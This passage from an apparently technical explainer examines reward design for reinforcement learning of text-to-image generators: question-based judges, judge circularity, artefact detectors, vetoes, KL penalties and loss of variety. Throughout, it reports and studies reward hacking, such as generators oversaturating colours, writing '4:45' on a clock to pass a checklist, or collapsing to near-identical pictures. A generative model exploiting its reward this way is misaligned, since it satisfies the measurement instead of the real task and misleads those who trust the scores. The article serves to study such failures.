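| 16 | 64.73 |
| 32 | 68.04 |
| 128 | 74.31 |
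| 256 | 75.55 |

The score was still rising at 256 candidates, although doubling the number added much less than before. On average, then, optimizing for the first judge produced pictures that the second model also scored higher, though an average can hide individual failures like the clock.

The reward alone can't distinguish these outcomes. Sabour and colleagues ran a toy experiment with points in two dimensions, where they knew the correct distribution. With 200 steps, two versions of the search had almost the same average reward, 0.964 and 0.967. But one version had crowded its points into a few small clumps, so its measured distance from the correct distribution was 3.016, compared with 0.065 for the other.

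### When one model has several jobs

A final score is weaker evidence if the model that gives it also helped build the reward. In Visual Jev, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions, proposed the labels for training the judge and graded the finished pictures. If GPT-5.4 tends to overlook whether two objects are properly connected, it might leave the connection out of the question list, so the generator wouldn't learn to draw it. It might then miss the same fault when grading and give a high score to pictures that people would reject.

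Li and colleagues acknowledge that shared preferences may have influenced their results. People verified the labels, which should have removed some of GPT-5.4's mistakes from the judge's training. But no independent evaluator compared the trained generators' pictures, and Li and colleagues say a human evaluation of this kind is still needed.

The circularity casts more doubt on some results than on others. One generator was trained on written grades from Qwen3.5-27B, without GPT-5.4's questions or labels, yet its score from GPT-5.4 rose almost as much as Visual Jev's. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on GPT-5.4's role in building the reward. Visual Jev's remaining lead is small enough that preferences it shares with GPT-5.4 could explain it.

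People did rank a fixed set of pictures, and Visual Jev had less of an advantage there. Its top choice had a severe identity error in 47.62% of the tasks, compared with 45.24% for the 27B judge and 46.03% for the small judge without this training. These differences are negligible with only 21 tasks. But Li and colleagues designed the reward specifically to check identity, and it did not reduce identity errors in this test.

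AlphaGRPO uses Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B as its training judge, and another Qwen model wrote the training prompts. Huang and colleagues warn that high scores on metrics close to the training reward may only reflect "reward overfitting", so they tested on GenEval, TIIF-Bench, DPG-Bench, WISE and the image-editing benchmark GEdit.

GenEval is the clearest case of an independent check because it uses an object detector unrelated to the training judge, though the detector misses some correctly drawn objects. Other benchmarks use a vision-language model to grade pictures. If the grader is a Qwen model, it could share the training judge's mistakes, so a higher score from it would be weaker evidence than the same score from an unrelated model.

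Testing on a different task is only a partial check. AlphaGRPO raised BAGEL's GEdit score by 0.52 without training on image editing, which a trick tied to particular training prompts would be unlikely to do. But a general habit that one family of judge models scores highly could carry over to editing. Human annotators who compared BAGEL's pictures from before and after training also favoured the trained version, and this result avoids the problem because their verdicts didn't depend on any of the models used in training.

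## What happens to everything no question asks about?

Suppose two pictures both show the requested brown dog on a bench, but in one the dog has five legs and a second bench floats in the sky. If the questions cover only the dog, its colour, the bench and the dog's position, an accurate judge gives both pictures full marks. The reward doesn't depend on image quality, unrequested content, or whether the generator draws the same dog every time.

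If a property that no question asks about affects how easily the judge recognises things, training can push it in a consistent direction rather than letting it drift at random. Suppose a picture of a dog in front of a blank wall gets 0.97 on every question, and one of a dog in a detailed park gets 0.94. Both pictures meet every requirement, but GRPO still favours the blank wall, and over many updates the parks may disappear. A KL penalty discourages such changes without anyone having to specify them. AlphaGRPO doesn't use one, and Arena's FLUX.2-dev training used one with a weight of only 0.0001.

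### What generators gave up

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an open model that both interprets and generates images, with four different rewards:

- HPS, a model of human preferences
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, which gives its score as a token probability
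- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training on HPS raised preference and aesthetic scores but lowered scores for composition and agreement with the prompt. Colours became oversaturated, and the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM had roughly the opposite effect. Each reward rose steadily while preference, aesthetic and technical quality scores fell, and the pictures became simpler and more centred on single objects. VQAScore did not rise consistently in any run, even though ORM, like VQAScore, uses a probability to judge how well an image matches the whole prompt.

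Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate improvements, but the colours stayed oversaturated because training still favoured HPS. Combining rewards also can't protect a quality that none of them measures. With every reward, the pictures had structural faults, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out whether reward models notice such faults, Hong and colleagues compared scores on 202 pairs of pictures. People had labelled one picture in each pair as free of artefacts and the other as flawed. Accuracy counts a tie as half:

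| Reward | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Flawed picture scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

ORM and Grounding DINO each gave both pictures the same score in more than 70% of pairs. When either scored the two pictures differently, it was right about three times out of four, so their main problem is that they usually miss the fault. HPS almost always gave the two pictures different scores, but it was right only slightly more often than chance.

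Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as a remedy. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the picture contains unrealistic artefacts and use 1 minus the yes-probability as the score. The question is the same for every prompt. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote it, using cases the model had got wrong among about 200 labelled examples. The final version mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate styles and surreal elements.

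The next table shows realism scores on WISE, a benchmark that GPT-4o grades, for the small and large versions of Janus-Pro:

| Training reward | 1B | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

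Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. It sometimes lowered the aesthetic score, which fell from 0.612 to 0.547 for the small model trained on HPS, perhaps because the colours became less exaggerated. The improvements were much smaller on LMM4LMM, a second benchmark, where the small model's total score with HPS and Grounding DINO rose from 0.985 to 0.993.

Hong and colleagues describe the artefacts as a universal form of reward hacking. The table only partly supports this, because the small model became more realistic with all four rewards, even without ArtifactReward. Realism covers more than artefacts, but many of the faults were probably there before training, and the rewards didn't remove them. The evidence of harm is stronger for the large model, which became less realistic when trained on HPS or Grounding DINO alone.

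### Asking about quality

Huang and colleagues found that adding quality questions to DVReward raised BAGEL's scores on TIIF-Bench but hardly changed GenEval. The scores from before training make this result easier to interpret:

| BAGEL, at 1,024 pixels | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 76.4 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| Semantic questions only | 76.3 | 77.7 | 87.3 |
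| Semantic and quality questions | 78.7 | 79.5 | 87.4 |

The score for short prompts rose only when the reward included quality questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that these questions prevent pictures that are correct but visually degraded. But both benchmarks mainly measure whether a picture follows its prompt, not how good it looks. Quality questions could raise those scores by making objects easier to recognise, or by repeating requirements, as two of the questions about the blue ship do.

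Evidence about appearance is weaker. In the human comparison on 200 prompts, annotators preferred the trained generator's visual quality in 43.0% of cases and the original's in 39.0%. If each prompt counts once, that is 86 prompts against 78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 1,000 other prompts, an aesthetic score that wasn't part of the reward barely changed, from 5.958 to 5.962. Visual quality seems to have held steady, but these tests only compare the trained generator with the original, so they can't show whether quality would have fallen without the quality questions.

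A quality question can also impose a choice that the prompt left open. For "A cat sits on a couch", one question is whether the fur is detailed and consistent with real cat fur. A cartoon cat would satisfy the prompt but probably score lower on this question, so the generator may learn to make photorealistic cats even when the prompt doesn't request them.

### Asking about unwanted additions

Checking for unrequested objects takes different questions from checking for requested ones. A checklist of requested content can even encourage extra objects, because they may make a required idea easier to recognise. For example, one prompt specified that children's toys should appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but a generator trained on preference and checklist scores also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table.

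Ban and colleagues address this with about 26,000 constraint questions for their 10,000 training prompts. Like the faithfulness checklist, the constraint reward is the fraction of "yes" answers rather than an average of yes-probabilities. The judge receives the original prompt along with the questions, so its answers can also come from the prompt instead of the image.

Additions are often welcome, though. Someone who asks for a "cat in red moccasins" probably doesn't mind an interesting background, while someone who asks for a spaceship "with no background" would. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open:

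| Label | Training prompts | Constraint questions | Used in the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3,140 | Explicit exclusions, background, style and a general question about unrequested details | Yes |
| Neutral | 4,443 | Only constraints stated in the prompt | No |
| Open | 2,405 | None | No |

(Labelling failed for the other 12 prompts.)

Two of the researchers checked the labels on 400 evaluation prompts. Their agreed labels matched Gemini's on 89.5% of prompts for the distinction that matters in training, whether a prompt is strict. Gemini labeled 120 prompts strict, and the researchers agreed with it on 100 of them. Using Gemini's labels would therefore have wrongly applied the constraint reward to about one in six of those 120 prompts.

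Applying the reward to every prompt did more harm than applying it only to strict prompts. In one published example, it removed unwanted decorations but also turned the background flat white. The generator trained this way won 60.5% of comparisons with the original FLUX.2-dev, while the one trained with the reward only on strict prompts won 64.2%. With PickScore in place of Arena's own preference model, the win rates were 52.0% and 58.1%.

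### Cancelling a reward instead of adding one

Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures from their best generator so far and found two recurring faults. The generator added garbled or unrequested text, and it made pictures photorealistic when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They introduced a detector for each fault.

The text detector checks whether a picture is free of garbled, meaningless or unintentionally repeated text. Unrequested text that is spelled correctly can still pass. The style detector applies only when the prompt calls for a non-photographic style. It checks whether the picture is more photorealistic than one the original generator made for the same prompt. It compares the two in both orders because judges can favour whichever picture comes first.

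When a detector finds a fault, it vetoes any positive preference score. Let z be the picture's preference score after normalisation, so that 0 is the average for the batch. Let v be 1 if a relevant detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The new preference score is

z − v × max(z, 0)

If a picture has garbled text, a preference score of +1.5 becomes 0, but a score of −0.8 stays at −0.8. A picture without a fault keeps its score. The software then adds the checklist score and, for strict prompts, the constraint score.

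The veto gives no bonus for avoiding a fault, because the generator could exploit one. If clean text earned extra reward, for example, the generator could get it by leaving every sign blank. But training compares pictures from the same prompt, so lowering one picture's reward raises the relative standing of the others, and a blank sign can still rank above a garbled one. The more important difference between a veto and a bonus may be that a veto can never subtract more than a picture's positive preference score.

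An ordinary added reward has no such limit. Suppose 10% of the pictures in a batch have garbled text, and the detector gives those pictures 0 and the rest 1. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.3, so normalisation turns the scores into −3.0 and +0.33. Avoiding rare garbled text could then matter more than everything else in the picture.

Vetoes worked better than bonuses in the experiments. With Arena's preference model, the generator trained with vetoes won 63.5% of comparisons with the original, while one trained with an added detector reward won 52.6%. With PickScore, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. But the vetoes apply only to the preference score. If a generator writes "4:45" on a clock to get a "yes" from the checklist, it keeps the checklist score, and the text detector should not flag the writing because it is legible.

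### What each part of Arena's reward contributed

Ban and colleagues tested each version of FLUX.2-dev against the original on 1,000 prompts, with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 as judges. For each reward, they saved the generator five times during training and used Gemini's verdicts on these same prompts to pick the best one, so Gemini's figures may be too favourable. GPT-5.4 had no part in that choice, which makes it the more independent check. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained version won, so 50 means no improvement:

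| Training reward | Arena's preference model: Gemini | Arena's preference model: GPT-5.4 | PickScore: Gemini | PickScore: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Preference and checklist | 58.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| With constraint questions | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| With constraint questions and vetoes | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

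A generator trained on the checklist alone won only 36.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 36.7% of those judged by GPT-5.4. Its pictures lost detail and sometimes left out the requested style or scenery. This is the most direct evidence that a question-based reward can make a strong generator worse overall. Other question-based rewards may not have this effect. Human annotators preferred the trained version in DVReward, which includes quality questions and uses a different generator.

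Combining the checklist with a preference score worked much better than using either alone. But adding more kinds of reward doesn't automatically help. An older recipe that combined PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore with occasional object and text checks won only 29.0% of comparisons judged by Gemini.

The benefit of constraint questions is less consistent than the paper's text suggests. In Gemini's comparisons, adding them produced gains of 5.3 percentage points with Arena's preference model and 0.4 with PickScore. In GPT-5.4's comparisons, the gains were 0.4 and 7.4 points, respectively. The text attributes gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points in Gemini's comparisons to constraint questions, but those figures match the gains of the final averaged generator.

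Vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, but a larger share of the generator's wins came from following the prompt (16% instead of 9%) and from clean text (9% instead of 3%). Ban and colleagues then averaged the weights of the two generators, one trained with vetoes and one without, which gave the best result in every column. Averaging two saved versions from a single training run with vetoes helped less, or not at all. This doesn't prove that the different rewards were responsible, because averaging two separate runs with the same reward might also have worked.

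People confirmed the main improvement in blind comparisons on Arena's site. FLUX.2-dev scored 1132.8 before training, 1190.3 with constraint questions but no vetoes, and 1202.1 after averaging. On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 69 points means winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. Most of the gain came by the middle stage, and the last 12 points are within the margin of error of about 13. Ban and colleagues trained each version only once.

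### Giving each quality its own judge

*WeLM-Image* has a separately trained judge for text rendering, alongside its checklist, aesthetics and naturalness judges. The aesthetic reward also includes a detector for deformed structures, because general vision-language models are poor at recognising them.

The text judge handles a case that Arena's detector can miss. When text is optional, the judge penalises only wrong or illegible text, but when text doesn't belong in the picture, it penalises any visible text, even if it is spelled correctly.

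The software normalises each reward within a group of pictures from the same prompt, then weights the rewards by the kind of prompt. The text reward gets more weight for typography prompts, and the aesthetics and deformity rewards get more weight for portraits. Before training, the developers remove prompts whose rewards barely vary, which should leave fewer groups where normalisation magnifies noise.

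For image editing, which it trains separately, *WeLM-Image* uses a stricter formula:

reward = P × (0.4 + 0.4 × C + 0.2 × Q)

P measures whether the picture follows the instruction, C whether it preserves what should stay the same, and Q its visual quality. All three run from 0 to 1. If P is 0, the reward is 0 however good the picture looks. If P is 1 but C and Q are both 0, the reward is 0.4, so an edit can ruin the rest of the picture and still be rewarded. An edit that follows half the instruction and leaves everything else intact gets 0.5.

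The published benchmark results are for a single model that combines the separately trained generation and editing versions, so they can't show how much any one judge contributed.

### The loss of variety

A question about a single picture can't detect a loss of variety across pictures. If a prompt asks for a dog, 12 pictures of the same golden retriever can each deserve full marks. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this loss of variety as a form of reward hacking and introduces a benchmark for it, DivGenBench. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) argues that most reinforcement learning methods for image generators focus on efficiency without addressing the problem.

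Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, explain how it arises when software uses rewards to steer generation. At intervals, the software copies promising candidates and drops others. The chance of choosing a candidate is proportional to

e^(λ × reward)

where λ controls how strongly the reward matters. Suppose four candidates have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. With λ = 0, each has a 25% chance of being chosen for any given copy. With λ = 10, the best candidate's chance is 53%, and with λ = 50 it is 99%. As λ grows, the software ends up with copies of one candidate. In one of their examples, this kind of steering produced four nearly identical pictures of two colliding viruses.

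Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In theory, the best generator under a KL penalty of weight β gives each picture its original probability multiplied by e^(reward ÷ β), rescaled to sum to 1. A smaller β therefore acts like a larger λ, and with no penalty, the best generator produces only the highest-scoring pictures. Real training stops long before this limit but moves the generator toward it.

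*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) measures the effect of a KL penalty in GRPO. The table shows the results for one generator. DreamSim measures how different the pictures look, recall how much of a reference set's variety they cover, and the Vendi score roughly how many distinct pictures there are:

| Reward and method | DreamSim | Recall | Vendi | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, no penalty | 0.380 | 0.199 | 36.9 | 0.593 |
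| PickScore, KL penalty | 0.415 | 0.295 | 43.7 | 0.550 |
| HPSv2, no penalty | 0.425 | 0.288 | 40.8 | 0.541 |
| HPSv2, KL penalty | 0.434 | 0.350 | 44.1 | 0.596 |

The penalty increased variety on all three measures with both rewards, and did the same for a second generator. It lowered the reward in only one of the four cases. AlphaGRPO left the penalty out because a small one didn't consistently improve scores on TIIF-Bench or GenEval. These results cast doubt on that reason, and the two benchmarks can't detect a loss of variety because they check each picture against its prompt.

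These measurements used preference scores, so they don't show how much a question-based reward reduces variety. The closest evidence comes from Hong and colleagues, who judged by eye that training on Grounding DINO or ORM led to simpler, less varied pictures.

Rounding answers to 0 or 1 might preserve variety, because a picture that meets every requirement then gains nothing from being easier for the judge to recognise. Zhai and colleagues use a similar idea in their steering method. Once a picture's reward passes a cut-off, the method puts less emphasis on raising it and more on making the pictures different. Nobody has tested whether rounding preserves variety in a question-based reward.

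### Whether more questions would be enough

Adding questions can't restore variety if ruling out pictures never makes a set more diverse. Under that assumption, Zhai and colleagues prove that raising the minimum reward can't increase diversity. The same reasoning applies to adding a question that every picture must pass, because it can only shrink the set of acceptable pictures or leave it unchanged.

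More questions can help with faults in individual pictures, but Arena's results suggest that each fix may expose or cause another problem. The checklist improved faithfulness but encouraged clutter. Constraint questions reduced the clutter but flattened backgrounds until Ban and colleagues restricted them to strict prompts. The resulting generator still produced garbled text and unwanted photorealism, which led to the vetoes.

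Ban and colleagues used a different repair for Ideogram 4. Training it with their method could badly damage its ability to render text, so they added a reward that compares the text in the picture with the text the prompt requested. They saw no clear reward hacking in the resulting generator and left out the vetoes. The generator's Arena score rose from 1204 to 1224.

Broader checks, such as Arena's general question about unrequested details, can catch faults that nobody has listed. A preference score or a KL penalty covers even more. But a judge may miss small details, a preference score may reward oversaturated colours, and a KL penalty penalises useful changes too, so it is still necessary to look at failures. On Arena's 1,000 validation prompts, the generator trained without vetoes clearly lost to the original 204 times, and the one trained with vetoes lost 234 times. Both lost on 92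 of the same prompts, and on those even the averaged generator won only 30.4% of comparisons.
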